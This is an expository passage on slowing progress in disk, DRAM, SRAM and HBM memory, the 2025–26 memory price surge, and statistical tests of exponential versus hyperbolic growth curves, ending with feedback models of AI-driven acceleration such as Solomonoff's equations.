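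Working memory holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. SRAM (static random-access memory) keeps each bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors, on the processor chip. It is very fast but takes up a lot of room. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) keeps each bit as a charge in a capacitor with a single transistor, which makes it slower but far cheaper. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips beside an AI processor, with a thousand or more connections to it.

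Disk, tape and flash keep their data without power. Disks and tape store bits as magnetised spots, and flash stores them as charge trapped inside transistors. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a response time of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for a DRAM module and tens of thousands of nanoseconds for a flash card.

Progress can mean more bits in the same area (density) or fewer dollars per bit. If a square inch of disk always cost the same to make, a 40% rise in density would cut the cost of a bit by 29%, because 1/1.4 is 0.71. But denser storage may need more expensive parts. In *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (2017), Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn found that the cost per bit was falling by less than 29% a year. They also point out that a disk's price includes its heads and electronics, while a tape's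 price covers only the cartridge.

Measured progress also depends on the kind of price used. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that goes back to 1956, uses the cheapest retail offer. Large buyers pay contract prices, which can move differently from retail prices. HBM has no public market, so its prices are analysts' estimates.

### Kryder's law

Kryder's law is named after Mark Kryder, whom Chip Walter profiled in *Kryder's Law* (Scientific American, 2005) when Kryder was chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Disks stored 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956, about 100 million around 1990 and 110 billion in 2005. The doubling time therefore fell from about 2.2 years in the first period to 1.5 years in the second, which in 2005 looked like acceleration. A straight line through the two doubling times, each plotted at the middle of its period, reaches zero around 2050. In hyperbolic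 growth, the doubling time also falls in a straight line to zero at a finite date.

Walter gave no formula for Kryder's law, and the formulas others supplied disagree. In Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008), density grows 1,000-fold every 10.5 years, doubling every 13 months. In The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014), it somewhat more than doubles every two years. Over twenty years, density would grow about 500,000-fold under the first version and about 1,000-fold if it exactly doubled every two years.

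Kryder himself forecast slower growth than the fast version. He told Walter to expect 400 or 500 gigabits per square inch within four years and a terabit in about six, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 years. In slides from the following year, Kryder (2006) used a growth rate of 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. He expected the recording method of the time to reach its limit at 0.5 to 1 terabit per square inch, after which disks would need new inventions.

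The obstacle was heat. A disk stores each bit in magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip their magnetization and erase the data. Thompson and Best had already warned that grains could not shrink much below ten nanometres. They thought progress would probably slow substantially once drives were ten to a hundred times as dense as those of their day.

In October 2011 floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories, and the price per gigabyte rose after falling for about thirty years. Rieber found that prices had been comparatively flat since then and attributed the slowdown to the floods. But David Rosenthal, who studies long-term data storage, showed on his blog dshr (2016) that the slowdown had begun in 2010, so the floods don't explain it, though they could have raised prices until manufacturers rebuilt. By 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times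 what the old trend implied.

The slowdown also made budgets harder to plan. Rosenthal modelled the cost of long-term storage, which depends on how quickly replacement disks get cheaper. When disks got 30–40% cheaper each year, as they did until 2010, the cost was low and the exact rate hardly mattered. Below 20% a year, the cost rose steeply and became very sensitive to the rate.

AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported that the industry still expected density to grow 30% a year, to 10 terabits per square inch in 2025. The pace of 1990–2005 would have given about 1,250 terabits. Even the slower forecast was too optimistic, as the largest drive that Seagate announced at the start of 2025 held 36 terabytes, about a third of the 100 terabytes in the roadmap.

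### The slowdown in DRAM and SRAM

Growth in DRAM capacity slowed earlier than growth in disk capacity. Rieber quotes the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, which says that manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for twenty years. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Ma and Patterson (the same David Patterson, now at Google) report 8-gigabit chips in 2014 and chips of up to 32 gigabits in HBM4, the 2026 generation of high-bandwidth memory, which amounts to two doublings in twelve years.

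A forecaster in the early 1990s would have expected far more. The standard DRAM chip held roughly 64 kilobits in 1980 and 16 megabits in 1992. This 256-fold gain is eight doublings in twelve years, or one every 1.5 years, which matches the textbook's rule. At that rate, capacity would double another 22.7 times by 2026 and reach about 100 terabits. That forecast is too high by a factor of about 3,250.

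The error would have been hard to spot at first. From 1998 to 2006, the forecast implies 5.3 doublings and the textbook's two-year pace gives four, so after eight years the chips would have been behind the forecast by a factor of only 2.5. The change of slope is much clearer over the next four years, with one doubling instead of the forecast 2.7.

Memory prices show the same slowdown a little later. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* reports that the inflation-adjusted price fell by an average of 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, doubling the memory per dollar about every 1.5 years. From 2010 onwards it fell by only 15% a year, a doubling time of 4.3 years, or by 12% a year in a second dataset. The average over the whole period hides this slowdown, as it does for Nordhaus's processors.

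In Rieber's data, the price of SRAM fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990. SRAM cells have recently almost stopped shrinking. The cell made by TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, measured 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process and 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process of 2020. Three years later, the cell in its main 3-nanometre process was the same size, although TSMC could fit about 1.6 times as many logic transistors into the same area. Its 2-nanometre process has made SRAM somewhat denser again. Because SRAM has shrunk less than logic, designers who want more fast memory on a chip have to give it a growing share of the area.

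### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Three large companies make most of the world's DRAM, and the number of silicon wafers they can process is fixed in the short run. *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026) reports that HBM used to take 2% of these wafers and was on course to take 20% by the end of 2026. This left fewer for phones and personal computers. HBM was also more lucrative at first. *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (Evertiq, 2025) reports that its price was more than four times that of ordinary DRAM in mid-2025. Cloud companies then began to order large amounts of ordinary server memory as well.

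Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), which draws on the market-research firm TrendForce. They rose by another 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) forecast a rise of 58–63% for the second quarter, and its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast 13–18% for the third. The forecast for the fourth quarter is 10–15%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Multiplying the midpoints of these reported and forecast rises gives a sixfold increase over fifteen months.

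That total depends on forecasts, and other figures would raise it to almost ninefold. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* has DRAM contract prices rising about 80% in the second quarter, about 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. DRAM makers' revenue fits the lower figures better, since it grew by about 60% in the second quarter and 25% in the third. This isn't conclusive, because revenue also includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026.

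Flash contract prices also rose, by 33–38% at the end of 2025, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* reports a rise of about 60% in the next quarter and forecasts 70–75% for the quarter after. Together with the 10–15% that TrendForce forecasts for the third quarter, these increases would make flash about four times as expensive as a year before.

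If prices fell by 15% a year, as they did in the 2010s, a sixfold rise would take eleven years to undo. Some comparisons look worse. In August 2026 TechSpot reported on charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire in which memory prices had returned to their 2007 level. Notebookcheck reported a contract price of $25 for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, 8.6 times the June 2016 price. But DDR4 is an old type of memory, and by then it had become more expensive than some of the newer DDR5.

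As with AI chips, the shortage raised prices without making the technology worse, and the number of bits per chip has kept rising slowly. But TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will reach 68% in 2027. Prices seem unlikely to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that they will rise further in the first half of 2027 and at best stay flat in the second.

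### Fast processors waiting for slow memory

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, also limits how much of a processor's speed is usable. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The doubling times were 1.6 and 2.4 years, and the ratio of speed to bandwidth grew almost fivefold.

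The gap matters most when a language model writes an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. If a model uses 70 billion one-byte weights for each token, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes. An H100 has five stacks of HBM that each deliver at most 819 gigabytes per second, or 4.1 terabytes per second in total, so reading the weights takes at least 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic is about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds at its top FP8 speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely speed up the answer.

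Operators partly avoid this problem by batching, or answering many users at once so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But the chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Long documents and models that generate long reasoning before answering make the problem worse.

HBM has improved steadily but not quickly. One stack delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and delivers 2,048 in 2026, a doubling every 3.25 years. Its capacity also grew 16-fold, with two doublings from denser chips and two from taller stacks. Taller stacks are harder to make, and Ma and Patterson find that HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging after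 the shortage ends.

### Whether a new technology can restore the pace

DRAM, SRAM and disks all improve more slowly than they did in the early 1990s. This slowdown, like the stall in clock speeds, rules out a law under which every information technology improves at a constant or rising rate. Kryder's law had been a favourite example of steady improvement. Nagy and colleagues mention that in 2010, the year disk prices left their trend, the writer Kevin Kelly used it to illustrate an "invariant slope".

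A defender of the law can reply that no single technology has to keep up the pace, because a new one may take over when the old one slows. This happened with disk drives, which the industry widely expected in the 1990s to reach a limit at 36 gigabits per square inch. By the time *Seventy Years of Magnetic Disk Drive Technology* appeared, densities had passed 130 gigabits per square inch and the largest drives held 750 gigabytes. Engineers had passed the expected limit by changing how they scaled the parts down and by turning the magnetised spots upright, so that each spot took up less of the surface.

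The next replacement took much longer. Kryder's team was already working in 2005 on heat-assisted recording, which warms each spot briefly so that the head can magnetise a more stable material, but Seagate did not sell such drives in volume until 2024. Rosenthal, in dshr (2013), discusses a "step and wait" model of such gaps, in which a technology jumps ahead, stands still for a while and jumps again. Its creators found that it fits many technologies better than a smooth exponential. The two models barely differ for magnetic disks up to 2009 because the steps were small and frequent, so forecasts based on those years could not predict how long the next wait would be.

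High Bandwidth Flash, which stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM, may bring a jump in AI memory capacity. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack with the same reading speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin each read, so it could hold a model's weights but not data that change with every token.

A tenfold gain in capacity is 3.3 doublings, which would take DRAM chips about twenty years at their pace since 2014. But the gain would come only once, and capacity would then grow at the pace of flash. Ma and Patterson put that pace at a doubling every three years, half as fast as DRAM in its best decades. To match those decades with tenfold steps alone, engineers would need a new step every five years. For growth to accelerate, each step would have to come sooner than the last or be larger.

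## Fitting the rival curves to the data

Growth in computing may have accelerated over the whole record, which begins in the nineteenth century, even though disks, memory chips and processors all improve more slowly today than they did in the 1990s. Nagy and colleagues tested this by fitting an exponential, a hyperbola and two other curves to the same data. They ruled out the exponential but could not choose among the other three.

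### Six series of record-setting machines

The data came from H. Koh and Christopher Magee, who in 2006 sorted information technology by what it does rather than how it works. Machines store information, transport it or transform it by calculation. Koh and Magee followed each function in two ways, with and without cost:

| Function | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
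| Storage | data per unit of volume | data per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transport | kilobits per second | kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

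Since each series follows a function, it continues when one technology replaces another. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

A machine enters a series only if it beats every earlier one. If five machines in a row offer 3, 5, 4, 9 and 7 MIPS per dollar, only those with 3, 5 and 9 count. This rule suits patchy data because the analyst needs to find only the best machine of each period. It also keeps stagnation in one product line from looking like the end of progress. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) favours the same rule and gives the example of optical lithography, where an apparent flattening did not last.

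A drawback of this rule is that a series of records can never fall, so the sixfold rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 would appear only as a lack of new points. If a chart ends at the last record, readers can't tell from it whether progress has stopped or the analyst has stopped collecting data.

Koh and Magee thought all six series were approximately exponential, and they estimated one constant growth rate for each.

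### How a straight line can fit well and forecast badly

They used linear regression on logarithms. If y is performance and t is the year, this means choosing α and β so that the line α + βt is as close as possible to the natural logarithm of y. The slope β is the growth rate, and 0.693/β is the doubling time.

Analysts often judge such a line by its R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. But when the data span many orders of magnitude, almost any rising line has an R² close to 1. The invented record is a hyperbola, with a doubling time that falls in a straight line from 4 years in 1950 to 2 years in 2000. A straight line through its logarithm, which implies a constant doubling time of 2.9 years, still has an R² of 0.992. If the hyperbola continues, the line is about a thousand times too low by 2025.

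The mistake shows up in the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the line. The invented record is about one doubling above the line at both ends and half a doubling below it in the middle. Random scatter wouldn't produce such a regular pattern. But real machines often differ from the trend by a factor of two or three, and that much scatter can hide a bend of this size.

### A single number for the bend

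Nagy and colleagues therefore used a more flexible curve, which bends by an amount that the data determine:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The shape parameter λ (lambda) determines how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the exponential e^(α + βt). When λ = 1, the curve is a straight line on an ordinary chart. When λ = −1, it is a simple hyperbola, which is one divided by a quantity that shrinks steadily to zero.

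This is the family of curves that solve dA/dt = kA^r, written differently. To see the connection, differentiate the formula:

dy/dt = β(1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ − 1) = βy^(1 − λ)

This is the growth equation with k = β and r = 1 − λ. An exponential has λ = 0 and r = 1, and a negative λ gives a returns exponent r above 1. In the invented record, λ is about −0.06 and r is about 1.06.

Dividing dy/dt by y gives the growth rate, β/(1 + λ(α + βt)). The doubling time is 0.693 divided by that rate:

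doubling time = 0.693(1 + λα)/β + 0.693λt

The first term is constant, so the doubling time changes by 0.693λ years every year. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when y becomes infinite. The choice between exponential and hyperbolic growth therefore depends on whether λ is reliably below zero.

The family leaves out the double exponential and the solution of dA/dt = A log(A)², which Ord lists among the equations with a finite-time singularity. This solution's doubling time falls to zero, as the hyperbola's does, but along a parabola instead of a straight line. Data that contradicted the hyperbola would therefore not rule out every curve with a finite-time singularity.

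### Errors that come in runs

An ordinary regression assumes that the error at each point is unrelated to the error before it. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals of Koh and Magee's straight lines and found that this assumption failed, as did the assumption of a straight trend. An exceptionally good machine can cause a run of similar errors, because every later record must beat it, so the next few points also tend to be above the trend.

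Nagy and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two errors decays as e^(−gap/ρ), where gap is the time between them, and estimated the decay time ρ from the data. If ρ is 5 years, errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.82, and errors ten years apart have a correlation of 0.14. For estimating an average, forty yearly points would then contain about as much information as four or five independent ones. An analyst who ignores this correlation gets far too narrow margins of error and may mistake a run of good machines for a change in the trend.

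Even with this allowance, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series. Koh and Magee's constant rates were averages over periods in which growth sped up.

### End dates with enormous errors

Each negative λ gives a year in which performance would become infinite. Nagy and colleagues calculated these years and concluded that the uncertainties were much too large to give a meaningful date.

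William Nordhaus's processor record shows how such errors arise. A straight line through his six postwar doubling times, each plotted at the middle of its period, falls by 0.008 years per year and reaches zero around 2190. But the standard error of the slope is 0.021, more than twice the slope. If the slope were one standard error steeper, the line would reach zero in about 2034, while a change of one standard error in the other direction would mean that doubling times were getting longer and would never reach zero.

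In this small fit, the postwar figures alone do not establish that doubling times shrank. Including the period before 1945, when Nordhaus's doubling time is more than 100 years, makes the acceleration obvious. The case against exponential growth therefore probably depends heavily on the oldest and least certain machines in the record.

### One bend or one break

If growth was slow before the war and fast after it, a smooth curve may be the wrong description. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a two-piece exponential, in which growth has one constant doubling time before a breakpoint and a different one after it. On a logarithmic chart, this curve is two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint.

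Researchers can disagree about where the break falls even in a single record. Nordhaus put it around the Second World War. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) holds that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression made a meaningful difference to the long-term trend. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". To avoid choosing the breakpoint by human judgment, they used a computer to find the one that made the data most probable. They did not treat the resulting dates as technological revolutions.

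A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this:

BIC = p × log(n) − 2 × log(likelihood)

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and the likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 40 points, each extra parameter adds 3.7 to the score, so including it improves the score only if it makes the data more than 6.3 times as probable. The Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less, gave similar results.

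| Curve | Parameters | Doubling time in the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | constant | loses to the hyperbola and the two-piece curve in all six series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | falls in a straight line to zero | beats the double exponential in four series |
| Double exponential | 5 | shrinks but never reaches zero | third overall |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | constant after the break | beats the hyperbola in five series |

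The hyperbola beat the two-piece curve in only one series, transport speed in kilobits per second. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences among the top three curves much too small to rank them clearly, and they did not rule out that the double exponential might forecast best.

Their test of the two-piece curve against the plain exponential counts the breakpoint as one ordinary extra parameter. But if there is no break, the breakpoint has no true value, and the computer can search the whole record for the date at which noise looks most like a break. Standard tables don't account for this search, so the reported significance is probably overstated. The estimates of λ also support rejecting the exponential, so that conclusion doesn't depend on this test alone.

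The most important result for forecasting is that the hyperbola and the two-piece exponential fit the data equally well. The two-piece curve has a constant doubling time after its break, so it predicts ordinary exponential growth from now on. Rejecting a single exponential for the last century therefore doesn't show that growth is accelerating today. Nagy and colleagues expected the two-piece curve to forecast poorly, however, because a trend that has changed once could change again.

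The same choice arises for the history of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, to two million years of output. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years and reports that a hyperbola fitted worse. In this model, growth is steady for most of history and accelerates in rare, short transitions. The next transition might bring much faster growth, but a curve fitted to data from the industrial era can't be used to predict its date.

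### A hyperbola without feedback

In their appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the hyperbolic family of curves without assuming that technology speeds up its own development, though people often take a hyperbolic fit as a sign that it does.

They suppose that an innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last one is met. If the requirements are many and roughly independent, the arrival date follows one of three standard distributions for the largest of many random numbers. They then argue that the unit cost at time t should be the negative logarithm of the probability that the innovation has arrived by t. Performance is one divided by cost, which gives the formula with λ.

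When λ is below zero, the innovation has a latest possible date. By that date the probability of arrival is 1, so the cost is zero and performance is infinite. This result depends mostly on the assumption that such a date exists, which is hard to defend for technology in general. Still, the derivation is a reason not to infer a mechanism from the shape of a curve.

### What happened to the population forecast

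All these comparisons use data that the analyst already had when choosing the curve. The harder test is how well a fitted curve matches later data, and there are now more than sixty years of later data for the 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained when the paper came out that von Foerster did not really believe the human population would become infinite, but the paper can still serve as a forecast of the years before its end date.

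Both curves in the table start from the 1960 world population of 3.0 billion and initially grow at 1.5% a year. One is a hyperbola with r = 2 that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, and the other is an exponential that keeps growing at 1.5%. Figures are in billions, and the last column gives United Nations estimates.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
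| 1980 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 31.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 146 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

The hyperbola was the better forecast of population for thirty years and then failed completely. Its good fit to two thousand years of history did not guarantee a good forecast for the next sixty-five. The exponential came within 3% of the 2025 population, partly by luck, because actual growth first rose above the curve's 1.5% a year and later fell below it. As a description of the past the exponential is absurd, since extending it backwards leaves a single person on Earth around the year 510.

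*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the peak in the population growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1970, about two decades before population itself fell behind the curve.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, interpret such an end date much as Sandberg does, as a sign that the growth regime must change before then. Population growth changed 56 years before the end date, so the date was little help in predicting when the trend would break.

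Population data do not even determine precisely when the fitted curve reaches infinity. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits the historical estimates reasonably well, after a small change in the exponent. Sandberg describes a later model that keeps growth proportional to the square of population but limits how fast people can reproduce. This limit removes the singularity, and growth has its inflexion point around 2000.

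Lists of historical milestones give even stranger results. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) fitted hyperbolas to two such lists, which include the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. For one list, the fitted number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. This implies an event of that rank every two years in 2025, two a year in 2028 and an infinite rate in 2029. For the other list, the rate becomes infinite in 2027. The researchers warn against using these fits for long-term prediction. In their model, new things arise from combinations of old ones in separate steps, and the count stays finite after any number of steps. It becomes infinite only when they replace the steps with a smooth curve.

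### A thousandfold improvement by 2030

In 2023 a forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, applied the same kind of extrapolation to computing. It extended Kurzweil's chart with a graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, which did 21.4 trillion single-precision FLOP/s for about $270. The post fitted a double exponential, according to which the doubling time of price-performance had shrunk to 0.93 years and was still falling. It forecast that price-performance would improve about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold if growth were exponential.

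The author could reasonably argue for ignoring the slower trends in recent studies because they cover only graphics chips and miss the jumps from one technology to the next. Anyone who assumed a constant doubling time at an earlier point on that chart would have underestimated later growth.

The fit was weak. The author admitted in the comments that it was "simply an eyeballed curve fit to Kurzweil's own curve". A doubling time of 0.93 years gives about 180-fold growth in seven years. For 1,000-fold growth in the same period, the doubling time would have to average 0.70 years. One commenter, a former chip designer, pointed out that successive hundredfold improvements in a public list of cheap machines had taken 6, 9 and 11 years, which means the doubling time had lengthened from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years.

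The post's table of chips also mixes measures. It labels the RX 7600's single-precision speed as 8-bit, and it lists Nvidia's H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is double the chip's ordinary rate, because it includes operations the chip can skip when half the numbers are zeros.

Three years of data now allow a first check. Over that period, price-performance should have improved 2.7-fold on an exponential path to 10-fold, 9.4-fold at a doubling time of 0.93 years, and about 12-fold on a smoothly accelerating path to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance for AI chips improved 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, which compounds to 3.3-fold over three years, with a range of about 2.5 to 4.6. That is close to the exponential path to 10-fold and far below the other two. To reach the forecast 1,000-fold by 2030, price-performance would have to double about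 every six months for four years.

Consumer graphics cards, the kind of product in the post, have done worse. AMD's RX 9060 XT, launched in 2025 at $299, does 25.6 trillion single-precision FLOP/s. That is only about 8% more per dollar than the RX 7600, before adjusting for inflation.

Some of the post's defenders expected prices to fall for economic reasons even if chips did not get much faster. One commenter cited reports that Nvidia's profit made up 80–90% of the price of its scarce AI chips. If competition removed all of that profit, price-performance would rise by a factor of 5 to 10. Another commenter replied that the reported margins left out the cost of research and perhaps of packaging and testing, so prices could fall less than this. Such a price cut can happen only once, and it would provide at most 3.3 of the 10 doublings in the forecast.

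### Testing a rule on past forecasts

An analyst can test a curve on existing data by hindcasting, which means hiding the later part of the record, fitting the curve to the earlier part and comparing its forecast with the hidden data. Repeating this from many starting years shows how large the errors usually are.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues published such a test in 2013, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. One of the six rules they compared was a generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

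Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They did about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every two years. Costs then fall by 20% every two years, as they would under Moore's law. The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If it rises, as in a boom, costs fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

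Farmer and François Lafond took the next step in 2016 by working out how wrong a Moore's-law forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm after T years is

K × √(T + T²/m)

where K is the size of the yearly random shocks and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the drift. With 20 years of data and shocks of 0.15, the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after 5 years and 2.6 after 20. Shocks that persist from year to year make the errors larger. In tests on 53 technologies, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual one well.

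*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* counts both studies as evidence that individual technologies improve exponentially in the long run. This need not contradict the rejection of the exponential in 2011. Koh and Magee's series run through several technologies in succession, from punch cards to optical disks, and each can improve exponentially at a faster rate than the last. The hindcasts mostly cover decades, over which a slowly bending curve is hard to tell from a straight one. The hyperbola was not among the six rules, so whether it forecasts better than the exponential remains largely untested.

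Later data give mixed evidence on the 2011 fits. AI Impacts used Rieber's extension of the MIPS-per-dollar series to 2014 to calculate a tenfold improvement about every five years since 1940 and every four years from 2000 to 2014. These correspond to doubling times of 1.5 and 1.2 years, which looks like mild acceleration. But Nordhaus had already found doubling times of about a year for 1985 to 2006, so the later figure need not mean that growth was still speeding up. Blok, in *Trends in Computing (2011)*, followed the prices of computer components up to January 2021 and found a dramatic slowdown by then.

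### Checking a published fit

A reader can catch most of these errors with a few questions:

- Does every point measure the same thing? A change of number format, class of machine or treatment of inflation can create a bend.
- Could the series show a decline? One that contains only records cannot.
- Does the acceleration survive without the oldest points? If not, it may be a single break in the past.
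- Did the analyst allow for errors that come in runs? Without that, the margins of error are too narrow.
- Did the hyperbola compete against a two-piece exponential, with a penalty for extra parameters? Beating one straight line is easy.
- How large is the standard error of the end date? If it runs to decades, the date is useless for planning.
- How would the same method have done with the last third of the data hidden? A high R² is no substitute for this test.

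## Feedback models that produce hyperbolic growth

A curve fitted to past data predicts the future well only if the process that produced the data continues. We can't identify that process from the fit alone, because a hyperbola can arise without feedback. The other approach is to write a mechanism as an equation and work out which curve follows. For computing, the mechanism usually proposed is a feedback loop in which better computers do some of the research that leads to still better computers. Depending on the details, such a loop can produce exponential, double exponential or hyperbolic growth.

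### The halving argument

Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI programs as good as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run on machines twice as fast, so they do two years of research in one, and the second doubling takes a year. The next takes six months, and the one after that takes three. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed doubles infinitely many times within four years.

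*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a short version of this argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Hutter considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He points out that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through an acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

This corresponds to r = 2 in the growth equation, since the doubling time halves whenever speed doubles. The date at which speed becomes infinite depends on how soon the programs benefit from their own improvements. If they move to faster machines continuously instead of just at the end of each doubling, it comes after 2.9 years rather than four.

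The argument makes the strong assumptions that only research takes time, with no waiting for factories or experiments, and that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each doubling needs 50% more research than the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years. If each needs twice as much as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes 2 years and growth is exponential.

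### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic complexity theory, added money to the argument. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations, in which a prime marks the change per year:

C′ = Rx

(log x)′ = AC

C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and starts at 1. Price-performance, x, also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, in units where R = 1 buys machines equivalent to the whole human community at the starting price. A is a constant here, although it grew in the earlier equations.

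In the first equation, the community grows by as much computing power as the money buys. In the second, the percentage growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that price-performance doubles every four years while C = 1, which gives A = 0.693/4 = 0.1733. When machines have doubled the community, the doubling time falls to two years.

To combine the equations, divide the gain in x by the gain in C. Since x′ = ACx and C′ = Rx, each small addition to C comes with AC/R times as large an addition to x. Adding these up from the start gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Put into the first equation, this becomes

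C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term outweighs everything else, and growth is hyperbolic with r = 2. The time C takes to grow from 1 to infinity is the integral of 1/C′ with respect to C over that range. With a = A/2 and b = R − a, this time equals arctan(√(b/a))/√(ab) if b is positive. For R = 1, it is 1.272/0.2813, or 4.52 years.

| Yearly spending, R | Years to infinity, as published | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
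|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Solomonoff's published figures are each about a tenth of a year too high, and Sandberg reprints them unchanged, but the error does not affect the argument. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the infinity by only 17 years, because price-performance keeps improving in the meantime and even a small budget eventually buys a lot of computing.

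Solomonoff also estimated costs for the model. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million, and he assumed that 10,000 such machines would match the computer science community. They would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and the model reaches infinity around 2036. That date assumes that the machines can already solve problems about as well as a person when the spending begins. Solomonoff thought that developing a general theory of problem solving, the main obstacle, could take from 1 to 50 years.

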